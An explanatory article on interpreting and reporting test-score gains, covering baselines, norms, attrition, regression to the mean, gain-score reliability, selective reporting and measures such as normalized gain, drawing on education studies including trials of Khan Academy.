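# Reporting test-score gains: baselines, norms and full distributions in education and in AI evaluation

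## What a score gain tells and what it leaves out

A gain score is a later test score minus an earlier one, for one test-taker or for the average of a group. Schools, software companies and governments cite gains as evidence that teaching works, and AI developers cite them when a new version of a model outscores the previous one. Specialists in educational measurement have debated how to interpret gains since at least the early 1940s. The hard part is knowing whose scores went into the two averages and how much the average would have risen without any programme.

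### An invented example

Suppose that two tutoring programmes for ten-year-olds both announce that average maths scores rose 10 points between autumn and spring. Both use the same test. Their full records, invented here, look like this:

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils tested in autumn | 100 | 100 |
| Pupils tested in spring | 98 | 70 |
| Autumn average, everyone tested | 185 | 215 |
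| Spring average, everyone tested | 195 | 225 |
| Announced gain | 10 | 10 |
| Autumn average of pupils who took both tests | 185 | 221 |
| Gain of pupils who took both tests | 10 | 4 |
| Usual gain of pupils with the same starting score | 6 | 5 |
| Spread of individual gains | half near 18, half near 2 | nearly all between 2 and 6 |

The baseline is the score level before the programme, measured under the same test conditions as the later score. To interpret a baseline of 185, a reader needs norms, which are statistics describing how a defined population, called the norm group, scores on a test or how much it usually gains. Here the norm group is all the country's ten-year-olds, whose autumn average is 200 with a standard deviation of 15.

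A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are. It is the square root of the average squared distance between each score and the average score. For scores of 180, 190, 200, 210 and 220, it is about 14. When scores follow a bell curve, roughly two-thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average. A percentile rank is the percentage of the norm group with lower scores. Programme A's baseline is one standard deviation below the national average, at about the 16th percentile, while Programme B's is at about the 84th.

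Programme B also lost 30 pupils, which researchers call attrition. The pupils who left had averaged 201 in autumn, while those who stayed had averaged 221. The pupils who stayed gained only 4 points, and the other 6 of the 10 announced points come from the departure of low scorers.

A score gain also includes ordinary growth, since children learn maths over a school year with or without a tutor. Programme A's pupils gained 4 points more than pupils with the same starting score usually do, and Programme B's stayers gained 1 point less. Neither programme had a comparison group, meaning test-takers who did not receive the programme but whose change was measured over the same period. Norms for usual growth are a weak substitute for one.

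Programme A looks better on every line except the last, which shows that half of its pupils gained only about 2 points, well short of the usual 6. "Average scores rose 10 points" is true of both programmes, but it doesn't show how little these pupils gained.

### The one-group pretest-posttest design

In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), the American psychologists Campbell and Stanley called testing one group, teaching it and testing it again the one-group pretest-posttest design. They wrote it as O₁ X O₂, where O₁ and O₂ are observations and X is the treatment. They thought it worth doing where nothing better was possible, but presented it as a "bad example" because many things besides X can produce a difference between O₁ and O₂.

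Campbell and Stanley call the effect of outside events history. In a 1940 classroom study, France fell while students were reading Nazi propaganda, and Campbell and Stanley thought the fall of France was a more likely cause of the students' changed attitudes than the reading. Maturation is change in the test-takers over time, such as growing older, more tired or more bored. Testing is the effect of having taken the test before. On intelligence tests, it raised newcomers' scores by an average of three to five IQ points, even when nobody told them which items they had missed. Instrumentation is a change in the measurement. For example, essay markers may grow stricter between the two tests, so both batches should be shuffled together and marked without knowing which came first. Lastly, if a programme picks pupils because they scored badly, their average will almost surely rise on the next test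 through regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to move back towards the average.

This list omits attrition because the design compares the same people with themselves, so a change in membership cannot create the gain. Programme B's announcement does not meet even this modest standard, since it compares 100 children with 70.

Scores can rise as much without an intervention as with one. The textbook chapter *Limitations of the pre-post design* describes an experiment, published by Bishop, Adams and Rosen in 2006, in which children with severe language problems played a computer game that trained them to understand sentences such as "the book is above the cup". Two groups played different versions, and both improved substantially on a test of grammar comprehension. A third group, which had only its usual lessons, improved just as much. Because the interval was short and the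 children's difficulties were persistent, the chapter attributes the gains to practice, meaning that the children had learned how the test worked. A highly reliable test does not prevent this, because high reliability means only that children keep roughly the same rank order from one sitting to the next, which they can do even if they all score higher.

Published studies still often lack a comparison group. Horst, Finney and colleagues (2021), in *The Credibility of Inferences from Program Effectiveness Studies*, reviewed 68 quantitative studies of university student programmes from four journals. Twenty-five had no comparison group, and only three assigned students at random. The reviewers found causal claims that the design, data or analysis did not support in 55 studies, and they accepted the causal claim of only one. The review covers a single field, and its raters were strict about unreported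 statistical checks, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere.

In some cases, a bare before-and-after gain does support a causal claim. Horst and colleagues allow it when the material is so specific or unusual that students could hardly have learned it anywhere else. If nobody in a class could read Georgian in September and most can in June, the Georgian lessons are the obvious cause. Campbell and Stanley made a similar allowance for physics laboratories, where an experimenter can shut out nearly all other influences. Neither condition comes close to holding for ten-year-olds' maths.

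### Can gain scores be trusted as measurements?

Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, argued that raw gains mislead because they are tied to the random error in the scores. A pupil who guesses badly in autumn gets a baseline that is too low, which inflates the gain measured in spring. Picking out "fast improvers" by raw gain therefore selects too many children who were merely unlucky the first time. Cronbach and Furby considered four uses of gain scores and thought only one was well served by a gain score of any kind. For comparing two treatments, they preferred final scores adjusted for where people started. They concluded that researchers who ask about gains should usually "frame their questions in other ways".

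The paper holds that, for a single group, the difference between the two averages is the best available estimate of the average true gain. Its critique undermines the use of one child's gain to judge that child, but Programme A's 10 points still describe the group.

The standard complaint about individual gains is low reliability. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, as opposed to error. If the scores are equally spread out before and after, the reliability of a gain is

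(r₁ + r₂ − 2r₁₂) / (2 − 2r₁₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests and r₁₂ is the correlation between them. Two good tests with reliabilities of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.80 yield gains with a reliability of only 0.50. Textbooks printed tables of such discouraging numbers for decades.

Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, pointed to the assumption of equal spread. Teaching often changes the spread, because some people learn more than others. Let k be the standard deviation before divided by the standard deviation after, and the formula becomes

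(k·r₁ + r₂/k − 2r₁₂) / (k + 1/k − 2r₁₂)

With the same two tests, if the spread of scores doubles from the first to the second (k = 0.5), the reliability of the gain rises from 0.50 to 0.72. As early as 1983, Rogosa and Willett used algebra and a worked example to dispute the claim that gain scores are "always unreliable", according to Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change*.

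Reliability in this sense is the ability to tell people's gains apart, so it depends on how much their true gains differ. Suppose that random error on each test has a standard deviation of 5 points, independently on the two occasions. The error variance (the squared standard deviation) of a gain is then 25 + 25 = 50. If half the pupils truly gain 18 points and half truly gain 2, the variance of true gains is 64, and reliability is 64 / (64 + 50), or about 0.56. If every pupil truly gains 10, the variance of true gains is zero and so is the reliability, although the test is just as precise. Williams and Zimmerman discussed this oddity, which they credited to a critic named Collins, in a follow-up commentary the same year. Even when reliability is zero, the group's average gain can be measured precisely. With 98 pupils, its standard error from measurement is only about 0.7 points.

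The reply shows that gain scores are not always unreliable, but Williams and Zimmerman added that many are, so each one has to be checked. Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough (2025) note in *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained from Nested Data* that the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), the American testing profession's code, call for a reliability figure wherever people interpret and act on differences between scores. In their own data on 1,517 students of 89 teachers in 32 school districts, gains were most reliable for individual students and least reliable for districts. Leaving teachers or students out of the calculation made the district gains look more reliable than they were. This is a reason for caution in ranking schools by growth, because averages over many pupils can each be fairly precise and still be too close together to rank.

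### Three questions that a gain is made to answer

People quote a score gain to answer at least three questions: whether the people tested improved, whether the programme caused the improvement, and whether other people would improve too. Campbell and Stanley called the second question internal validity and the third external validity. They regarded internal validity as the minimum needed to interpret an experiment, and thought that no study settles external validity completely.

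The most modest of the three questions is whether these people improved. Answering it does not require a comparison group, but it does require testing the same people both times under the same conditions. The missing information about leavers makes the question impossible to answer for Programme B. A switch to an easier test or a more generous marker would cause the same problem, and practice with the format can raise scores without improving anyone's grasp of maths. The spread of gains also matters, because "these pupils improved by 10 points" is a poor description of a group in which half gained about 2.

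Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of Programme A's 10-point gain pupils would have made without tutoring. Subtracting the usual 6 points helps, but the remaining 4 may not be due to tutoring, because families who sign up for it may differ from the families behind the norms in motivation, money, or what else they do for their children. Campbell and Stanley gave much the same reason for calling the reference group of a standardized test "almost useless" as a control group in studies that test a group only once, after the treatment. A report also has to state how pupils got into the programme, because if they were selected for low scores, regression to the mean may explain part of the rise.

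Even when a study shows that a programme caused a gain, the result may not hold for other people. Suppose a proper experiment showed that tutoring added 4 points for children who started at 185. A head teacher whose pupils average 215 would learn little from it, and would learn nothing from a report that left out the baseline. To judge whether a result applies to their own pupils, readers need to know who took part, who declined, where participants started and which of them gained. The first test can also limit how widely the result applies, because sitting it may make pupils more responsive to the lessons than untested pupils would be. Of the 68 studies that Horst and colleagues reviewed, only seven reported drawing their participants at random, so in most of them generalising from the participants to other students rested on judgement.

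### Choosing among true numbers

According to Programme B's records, the average score of everyone tested rose 10 points, while continuing pupils gained 4 points, 1 point less than the usual gain. All these figures are accurate, so a brochure that prints only the 10-point rise is selective but contains no false statement. The person who chose that figure may be quite sincere.

The same data can correctly be described as showing a gain or a loss, depending only on which subgroup is chosen. Campbell and Stanley constructed a set of scores with no overall change. The average was 10 on both tests, the spread stayed the same, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.50. Pupils who scored 7 on the first test averaged 8.5 on the second, an apparent gain of 1.5, while pupils who scored 7 on the second test had averaged 8.5 on the first, an apparent loss of 1.5.

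Whoever reports a gain can also choose the period and the measure. A gain from autumn to spring leaves out whatever pupils forget over the summer. If many of a school's pupils score just below a pass mark, a small rise in points can produce a large rise in the pass rate. Campbell and Stanley described a further problem, in which experimenters use a control group to confirm an overall effect but ignore it when they ask which pupils benefited most. The weakest pupils then seem to have gained most, partly because low scores tend to rise anyway.

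The more figures there are to choose from, the more chance contributes to the best one. A school network with five year groups, two subjects and three possible periods has 30 gains to choose from. If these gains are independent and differ only by luck, which typically moves each by about 2 points, the largest will on average be about 4 points above the typical one. The people who publish it prominently may sincerely believe that it shows which year group was taught best.

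Researchers can guard against selective reporting by choosing the group, period, measure and comparison before seeing the results, or by printing all the figures. Campbell and Stanley preferred to count pupils who enrol and then skip the sessions, provided they took both tests, even though this makes a programme look less effective. Dropping these pupils leaves the treated group with a larger share of conscientious and healthy pupils than the comparison group, because nobody drops the equivalent pupils there.

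## Establish whose scores are counted

Programme B lost 30 pupils between its two tests, and their departure alone supplied 6 of its announced 10 points. Readers can catch such an error only if the report prints head counts for every stage, from the pupils who could have taken part to the pupils behind the published average. Here are the counts for an invented maths app in one school:

| Stage | Pupils | Why the number fell |
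|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 400 | |
| Enrolled | 250 | 150 families did not sign up |
| Tested first | 240 | 10 pupils missed the autumn test |
| Tested last | 200 | 40 pupils left or missed the spring test |
| Analysed | 30 | 170 pupils used the app for less than the recommended time |

If the company now announces that "pupils gained 12 points", the claim is based on 30 children, or 12 percent of those enrolled. Pupils who arrive mid-year and take only the spring test should be reported separately, because they can change the spring average even though they have no autumn scores.

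The drop from 400 to 250 is selection on entry. Families who sign up may differ from those who don't, and the difference can be large when parents choose the school and pay $40,000 or more a year, as fivetwelvethirteen's *Alpha School's Secret Sauce* notes of one private American network. The drop from 250 to 200 is attrition. In the last drop, the analyst excluded 170 children by amount of use, although they had enrolled and taken both tests. A table like this cannot show whether somebody chose a subgroup after seeing the results, for example by looking through the 30 gains, finding that the ten-year-old girls did best and writing the press release about them.

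*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) gives counts of this kind for a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Some grades, chosen at random, used the maths practice site Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their remedial maths sessions, and the others carried on as usual. The schools rostered 8,276 pupils, counting each pupil once per term. Of these, 7,311 had a score at the end of the term and 6,902 had scores at both the start and the end. The share missing one or both scores was 16.7 percent in the grades with the software and 16.5 percent in the others.

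Reviewers of trials look at the share of participants lost overall and the gap in loss rates between groups. The What Works Clearinghouse, the US Education Department's reviewer of education research, warns that either can bias a comparison when the people who remain in one group differ systematically from those who remain in the other. Guidance from OPA (2023), the US Office of Population Affairs, allows a gap of up to about 6 percentage points when 10 percent of the sample is missing, and a smaller gap when more is missing. A before-and-after report has no second group whose losses might offset its own, so even a modest loss needs explaining.

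### A rise in which nobody improves

Suppose five pupils score 180, 190, 200, 210 and 220 in autumn, an average of 200. None of them learns anything, so each would get the same score in spring. But the two weakest leave at Christmas. The remaining three average 210 in spring, and the school can announce a gain of 10 points.

Matching the pupils, so that only those with both scores count, brings the gain down to zero, which is correct. But now suppose that the three who stayed each gained 6 points, and that the two who left would have gained nothing by spring. The matched gain is 6, while the average for all five would have been 3.6. Matching prevents changes in membership from being counted as growth, but it doesn't show how much the pupils who left would have gained. Their autumn scores aren't enough to work this out, since some pupils may leave because they are learning less than others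 with the same score.

Nissen, Donatello and Van Dusen (2018), in *Missing data and bias in physics education research*, estimated how large this second error can get. They found 28 studies of introductory physics courses that reported scores before and after teaching, 23 of which dropped every student with a missing score. In the three studies that compared grades, students who took part averaged a B-minus and those who didn't averaged a C.

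They then simulated 15 courses of roughly 1,000 students each, varying how well students scored and how many earned each grade. Because the data were simulated, they knew the true average. They deleted final scores at five levels of participation, using rates modelled on 1,310 real students. At the middle level, 96 percent of A students and 4 percent of F students kept their final score. Dropping the incomplete records made the final average too high in every case, by between 0.7 and 12.8 percentage points. In the worst case, a true average of 57.4 percent came out as 70.2 percent. The starting average also rose, but by less than 2.2 points, so most of the error inflated the gain. The average gain in the published studies was 23 points.

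Dropping incomplete records can also hide a real difference. One simulated course had weak grades and 37 percent participation, and another had strong grades and 81 percent. Students in the second learned more on average, but the complete records showed almost no difference because the first course had lost so many of its low scorers.

The remedy that Nissen and colleagues recommend is multiple imputation. The analyst uses the complete records to predict each missing score from whatever else is known, such as the first test and the course grade. The software then finds a few students, usually five, whose predicted scores are close to that one, and copies the real score of one of them at random. It repeats this to make several completed data sets, and the analyst calculates the result in each and averages the answers. The variance of the final figure is

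T = U + (1 + 1/M)·B

where M is the number of completed data sets, U is the average of their ordinary error variances and B is the variance between their answers. Say five data sets give average gains of 3.2, 4.0, 3.5, 4.4 and 3.9, each with a standard error of 0.5. The combined gain is 3.8, U is 0.25, B is about 0.215 and T is about 0.51. The standard error is the square root of T, or about 0.71 instead of 0.5, and the increase reflects how little anybody knows about the missing scores.

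In the simulations, the final average estimated by imputation was off by −0.3 to +1.9 points, a much smaller error than dropping records produced. But the simulations favoured imputation, because whether a score went missing depended only on the student's grade, which was in the data. If real students skip the final test because they have stopped studying and their grades don't yet show it, imputation will overstate their scores too. A school without a statistician can at least recalculate the average gain under a pessimistic assumption. Programme B's 70 stayers gained an average of 4 points, and if the 30 leavers had gained nothing, the average for all 100 would have been 2.8.

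### When the successful pupils leave

Attrition can also make a programme look less effective than it is. In the Tennessee trial, pupils left the remedial sessions once their scores were good enough. If the software worked, more of the pupils using it would leave, and an analysis of those still attending would compare the pupils it had failed to help with an ordinary group of remedial pupils.

After a pupil's first scheduled term, Oreopoulos and Low therefore kept the pupil in the analysis for every term with both test scores, even if the pupil no longer attended. By the last term, 40 percent of those counted were no longer in remedial maths. Restricting the analysis to current attenders would have doubled the gap in starting scores between the two groups, from 0.044 to 0.088 standard deviations, with the software group behind. The estimated effect per term hardly changed (0.039 against 0.040),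 so although such a restriction can bias the estimate, it made little difference in this case.

Counting every assigned pupil also dilutes the effect, since pupils who have left the sessions no longer use the software. In the second year, the effect was about 0.08 standard deviations for all assigned pupils, of whom 61 percent were attending at any given time. Dividing the effect by that share gives 0.14 for those who took part. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Khan, prefers this larger number and describes it as the gain of pupils who stayed in the programme for the whole second year. But no one compared the pupils who stayed in each group, and the division assumes that pupils got no benefit from the programme after leaving. If they kept some benefit, the effect on participants was below 0.14.

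### The 5 percent problem

Sellers of learning software usually report gains for pupils who used the product as recommended. Laurence Holt's *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024) examines how many pupils do so. It lists the published effects for these pupils from four products: 0.26 standard deviations for Khan Academy, 0.22 for i-Ready, 0.20 for DreamBox and 0.14 for IXL. In Khan Academy's study, 4.7 percent of pupils used the product for the recommended minimum of 30 minutes a week. Holt called the shares for the other products "similarly low" but gave no figures, so the 5 percent in the title is based on Khan Academy alone.

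Federal rules require low-performing American schools that spend certain federal funds to buy products with evidence from at least 300 pupils, but as Holt pointed out, the rules don't specify what share of all pupils those 300 must be.

The Khan Academy figure comes from *Estimating the causal effects of Khan Academy MAP Accelerator across demographic subgroups*, by Grimaldi, Weatherholtz and Millwood Hill. MAP Accelerator is a version of the site that sets practice according to a pupil's results on MAP Growth, a widely used American test. The study covered 181,000 pupils who took the test in both autumn and spring of 2020–21. It compared those who practised for at least 30 minutes a week with those who practised for less than 15. It left out pupils who never used the software, partly because they differed too much from the others at the start. It measured progress with the conditional growth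 index, which is how far a pupil's gain lies above or below the usual gain for pupils in the same grade with the same starting score, in standard deviations of those gains.

If 4.7 percent of pupils gain an extra 0.26 and nobody else gains anything, the average gain over all pupils is 0.047 × 0.26, or about 0.012. That is slightly too low, because the 9 percent of pupils who practised for 15 to 29 minutes also did 0.15 better than the light users. Including them brings the average to just under 0.03. A district that buys the software for all its pupils should expect an average gain closer to 0.03 than to 0.26, unless it can get far more of them to practise.

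The software may not have caused even the 0.26. A fourth-grade teacher whom Holt quoted observed that motivated pupils are more likely to choose to use it. The data in Grimaldi and colleagues gave this some support, since pupils who used the maths software more also improved more in reading, which maths practice should hardly affect. The researchers got 0.26 by subtracting the reading difference from the maths difference. This removes the effect of, say, helpful parents only if those parents help equally in both subjects.

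Teacher, school and district together accounted for 57 percent of the variation in time spent, so a threshold of 30 minutes a week may select well-run classrooms as much as keen pupils. Pupils in those classrooms might have done well with paper worksheets. Khan Academy's own list of its evidence, Grimaldi's *Multiple Studies Show Khan Academy Drives Learning Gains*, puts the 30-minute comparison in the lowest of three tiers, among the correlational studies.

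Usage rules also shrink academic samples. *A systematic review of AI-driven intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) in K-12 education* describes a study of arithmetic practice by Ökördi and colleagues that began with 2,187 pupils. The researchers removed pupils with too many missing answers or too little participation, which left 810, or 37 percent.

### Comparing pupils with themselves

Khan Academy had answered part of the motivation objection before Holt's article appeared. Khan Academy's *Elevating Math Scores* first repeated the comparison by usage for 2021–22, when 18,009 of 329,957 pupils, about 5.5 percent, reached 30 minutes a week. It then took 102,446 pupils who had been through the autumn and spring tests in two successive years, and asked whether those who changed their use also changed their growth. The model treats a pupil's growth in a given year as a sum:

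growth = pupil + teacher + year + b × hours + everything else

The "pupil" term covers everything constant about a child, including any steady level of motivation. Subtracting one year from the next cancels this term, so b is estimated from changes in hours. About 49 percent of the pupils increased their use and 36 percent reduced it. Each extra hour in the year was associated with a growth index 0.018 higher, so 18 extra hours would predict a rise of about 0.33. Fewer than 1 percent of pupils increased their use by that much. The average change was 1.1 hours, which corresponds to about 0.02 on the index.

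This is an improvement on comparing keen pupils with reluctant ones. Yamkovenko, Weatherholtz and Grimaldi, in *New study finds every minute spent on Khan Academy can lead to learning gains*, are right that stable traits such as family income drop out. But motivation is stable only for some children. A twelve-year-old who decides this year to take maths seriously may practise more and also listen more in class, and the model's estimate for the software will include the effects of both. The same problem arises with a new private tutor, or a teacher who returned from a training course with several good ideas, including using Khan Academy. The two years also spanned the recovery from the pandemic, when growth rose by half a standard deviation on average. The "year" term removes the part of the recovery common to all pupils, but not any extra recovery in schools that also increased their use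 of Khan Academy. Pupils were counted only if they were present for four tests.

Eames, Brunskill and colleagues, in *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (2026), went further, using three years of data on more than 200,000 pupils. Two of the five researchers work for Khan Academy, and Emma Brunskill sits on its research advisory board. The researchers replaced each child's practice time with the average of the child's classmates, so that one pupil's sudden enthusiasm could not drive the result, and compared the same teachers and schools across years. A classroom averaging 6.6 hours of practice a year, or about 11 minutes a week, scored 0.031 standard deviations higher than it would have with no practice. At 30 minutes a week, the projected gain was 0.085. These are standard deviations of test scores, not of growth, so they cannot be compared directly with the 0.26.

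Yamkovenko acknowledges in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* that changes in teaching that coincide with more practice could still distort this result. He reports that in this study, increases in maths practice did not go with better reading scores, which counts against a general improvement in teaching. But this check would not detect a change that affected only maths, such as the arrival of a new maths coach.

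In Stanford University's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* (2026), Brunskill said she had expected pupils to need a minimum amount of practice before they benefited, and was surprised to find that gains rose with practice in a roughly straight line. Holt wrote that the other 95 percent see "minimal gains, if any". An effect of 0.031 is small, but it seems to grow with every hour of practice rather than starting at 30 minutes a week. Brunskill also advises teachers to watch how many skills pupils master rather than how long they spend. That may be good advice for teaching, but it is a poor rule for deciding whose scores to report, because mastering skills is already a sign of learning.

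### Choosing pupils by their gains

The extreme case is a report on "pupils who responded to the programme". Because these pupils are chosen for their gains, the report will show a large gain even if the programme did nothing.

To see how large, take the same random error as in the earlier reliability example, 5 points on each test, and suppose that no pupil's true score changes. The observed gains then average zero with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If errors follow a bell curve and the analyst keeps the top share p of pupils by gain, their expected average gain is

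7.1 × φ(z) / p

where z is the cut-off that leaves a share p above it and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve there. The last column below gives the expected change if the same pupils sit a third test, still without any true change.

| Pupils kept | Expected gain, first to second test | Expected change, second to third test |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | +5.6 | −2.8 |
| Top quarter | +9.0 | −4.5 |
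| Top tenth | +12.4 | −6.2 |
| Top twentieth | +14.6 | −7.3 |

Half of each false gain is good luck on the second test, and regression to the mean takes it away on the third.

Picking the best of several classrooms is a milder form of this, because errors partly cancel within a class. With twelve classrooms of 25 pupils and the same test, the best classroom would gain about 2.3 points by luck alone. An AI developer that published only the tests on which its new model had improved would make a similar selection.

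An analyst who suspects that some pupils really respond better can use the autumn and winter tests to identify them, then report their growth from a new test in late winter to the spring test. Measuring growth from the original winter test would understate it, because pupils chosen partly for their high winter scores tend to have been lucky on that test.

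## Report the starting level and the size of the gain on a stated scale

To interpret a gain, readers need to know where the pupils started and how much learning a point on the test represents. Two pupils who each gain 10 points on a test marked out of 100 may not have learned the same amount if one goes from 50 to 60 and the other from 85 to 95.

### Ceilings, floors and unequal units

A pupil who starts at 95 out of 100 can gain at most 5 points, however much she learns. This limit is called a ceiling. A test that is too hard has a floor, where pupils can learn a good deal and still score zero. In a Center for Global Development working paper, *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*, Rossiter, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe reading camps in Uttar Pradesh, India, where 1,725 children could not identify letters at the start. By the end, 810 of them could identify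 letters and another 311 could read words. A test of how fast children read a passage would not have shown this progress.

The paper also calculates how much ceilings and floors can distort a result. In its example, a programme raises children's true reading ability by one standard deviation, and researchers measure the gain with two tests. One counts the words a child reads correctly in a minute. The other places the child at one of four levels, from knowing no letters to reading a short paragraph. Where most children can already read, the word count shows an effect of 0.98 standard deviations, close to the true effect, but the four-level test shows only 0.35 because most children start at the top level. Where few can read, the word count shows 1.47 and the four-level test 1.11. The word count is too high because nearly everyone in the comparison group scores close to zero, so the researchers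 divide the gain by a very small standard deviation.

Points can also differ in value well away from either end. The Rasch model, a standard model of test answers, relates a pupil's chance p of answering a question correctly to the pupil's ability θ and the question's difficulty β:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − β

If all the questions are equally hard, going from 50 to 60 percent correct raises θ by 0.41, while going from 85 to 95 percent raises it by 1.21. On this scale the second pupil improved about three times as much as the first. But treating equal steps in θ as equal amounts of learning is also an assumption, and the choice of scale can change a published result a great deal. Rossiter and colleagues cite a case in which the same answers gave an effect of 0.32 standard deviations as a raw score and 0.66 on a scale from item response theory, the family of models that includes Rasch's.

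### Four ways to express a gain

The table shows four common ways of describing the gain in Programme A, the invented tutoring programme. Its pupils' scores rose from 185 to 195, when the usual gain was 6 points and the national standard deviation was 15.

| Expression | Formula | Programme A | Useful when | Misleading when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw points | post − pre | 10 points | readers know what a point means | tests differ, or many scores are near the ceiling or floor |
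| Standardized effect | (post − pre) / standard deviation | 0.67 | tests have different units | groups differ in spread, or the report omits which standard deviation it used |
| Normalized gain | (post − pre) / (100 − pre) | none, since scores are not percentages | classes take the same percentage-scored test | individual pupils start near 100 |
| Multiple of usual growth | gain / usual gain | 1.7 times | usual growth is large and printed alongside | usual growth is close to zero |

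All four leave out the starting score, which has to be printed separately.

### Normalized gain

Normalized gain, a measure from physics teaching, is a class's average gain divided by the largest gain it could have made. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, calculated it for 62 introductory mechanics courses, whose 6,542 students took a test of basic concepts before and after the course. A class that goes from 40 to 70 percent has gained 30 of a possible 60 points, so its normalized gain is 0.5. A class that goes from 80 to 90 percent also has a normalized gain of 0.5, because closing half the distance to a perfect score counts the same from any starting point.

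Hake preferred normalized gain because it was almost uncorrelated with starting scores (+0.02). Raw gains correlated with starting scores at −0.49, so a course with well-prepared students tended to look badly taught. The 14 traditional courses had an average normalized gain of 0.23, and the 48 courses built around discussion and activities with immediate feedback averaged 0.48. Hake had asked for data at talks and on mailing lists, which he acknowledged favours outstanding courses. Such a sample can still show whether the newer methods can do much better than lectures, which was his question, but 0.48 may be too high for a typical course that uses them.

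Later researchers disagreed about whether normalized gain is independent of the starting score. *Normalized gain*, a guide for physics teachers (McKagan, Sayre and Madsen, 2016), reports that Coletta and Phillips found a positive correlation in 2005, while Von Korff and colleagues found none in a 2016 meta-analysis. *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016) reports a correlation of 0.43 between normalized gain and the starting average, based on 4,551 students in 89 science and maths courses. For Cohen's d, which divides the gain by the pooled standard deviation of the two tests, the correlation was −0.11, too small to distinguish from zero.

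The choice between the two measures affected conclusions about men and women. Men had the larger normalized gain in 33 of 43 courses but the larger standardized effect in only 22. Men had started with the higher average in 41 courses, and a higher start makes the normalized gain larger for the same gain in points. If men go from 50 to 65 percent and women from 40 to 55, both gain 15 points, but the men's normalized gain is 15/50, or 0.30, and the women's is 15/60, or 0.25.

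Nissen and colleagues conclude that normalized gain is biased in favour of groups that start high. Their correlation is not enough to prove this, because students who arrive knowing more may also learn more, and a sound measure would then show larger gains for them. The dispute is about whether points near the top of the test are harder to earn, and we can't tell that from either formula. Some researchers still defend normalized gain, including Coletta and Steinert (2020) in *Why normalized gain should continue to be used*.

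### The gain of averages and the average of gains

Hake calculated normalized gain from class averages. Many researchers instead calculate it for each student and then average the results, which can give a very different answer. Suppose nine students go from 40 to 70 percent and a tenth drops from 95 to 80. The class average rises from 45.5 to 71, a normalized gain of 25.5/54.5, or 0.47. The nine students each have a normalized gain of 0.5 and the tenth has −15/5, or −3, so the individual gains average only 0.15. Individual normalized gain also can't be calculated for a student who starts at 100 percent.

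Marx and Cummings proposed a fix called normalized change, which divides a loss by the starting score instead of by the points left to gain. The tenth student then scores −15/95, or −0.16, and the class averages 0.43. In the data of Nissen and colleagues, the three versions gave similar results for whole courses, with correlations of at least 0.93. But the researchers had first removed 43 final scores that were implausibly far below the starting scores, and these would have lowered the average of individual gains the most.

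Measurement error also lowers the average of individual normalized gains (Navarrete, Giaconi and colleagues, 2024, *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used*). Take a student whose true score goes from 80 to 90, a normalized gain of 0.5. If luck moves the first score up or down by 10 points, to 90 or 70, the measured gain is 0 or 0.67, for an average of 0.33. In a large class, these errors nearly cancel in the average first score, so the gain calculated from the class averages stays close to 0.5.

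McKagan and colleagues see some advantages in averaging individual gains, because it forces the analyst to use only students who took both tests and allows a direct comparison between one student and the class. An analyst can get the first advantage without the distortion by applying Hake's formula to those students' average scores on the two tests. The report should also name the method, since McKagan and colleagues found that some researchers print Hake's formula but average individual gains instead.

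### The weighted gain score

A group at University Hospital Würzburg in Germany has proposed multiplying each gain by the starting score. Its weighted gain score is

(post − pre) × pre / µ

where µ is a constant, originally set at 50. A student who goes from 40 to 70 percent scores 30 × 40/50, or 24. In 2026 the group published its own assessment of the formula, by Aliyev, Backhaus and colleagues, in *Comparing the Weighted Gain Score and a Rasch-Based Approach*. They used the answers of 170 medical students to nine questions on goitre, before and after a lecture or a video podcast. Weighted gains correlated at 0.93 with gains in Rasch ability. Both methods also found that students classed as traditional learners gained more from the lecture than those classed as "digital natives".

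The formula can still give absurd results. A student who goes from 10 to 100 percent scores 90 × 10/50, or 18, while one who goes from 40 to 70 percent scores 24. A student who starts at zero always scores zero. Aliyev and colleagues acknowledge the problem with zero but say it rarely arises in multiple-choice tests, where guessing usually earns a point. They also report a correlation of 0.92 between the two methods among 1,000 simulated students. But those students had a 50 percent chance of answering each question correctly on both tests, so none of them learned anything. The correlation shows only that the two methods rank random changes similarly.

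Changing µ multiplies every score by the same factor, which doesn't affect statistical tests but does change the published number. The gap between the two kinds of student in the lecture was about 19 points with µ at 30, 12 with µ at 50 and 8 with µ at 70. Aliyev and colleagues also suggest that evaluators may set µ separately for each cohort when comparing teaching methods, which can reverse the result. Suppose everyone in one cohort starts at 30 and gains 20 points, while everyone in another starts at 70 and gains 15. With µ at 50 for both, the formula gives the first cohort 12 and the second 21. With µ set to each cohort's starting average, it gives the first 20 and the second 15. The formula is quick and works in classes too small for a Rasch analysis, but raw gains printed beside starting scores have the same advantages and are easier to understand.

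### Give both the raw and the standardized figure

Researchers now usually compare education programmes using standardized effects. Rossiter and colleagues examined 171 peer-reviewed papers that measured reading or language among primary-school children in low- and middle-income countries. The share reporting a standardized effect rose from 37 percent before 2010 to 87 percent since 2020, while the share reporting a raw effect fell from 78 to 43 percent. Forty papers, or 23 percent, reported both. Most of these effects are differences between a programme group and a comparison group, but the same problems arise when an analyst standardizes a before-and-after gain.

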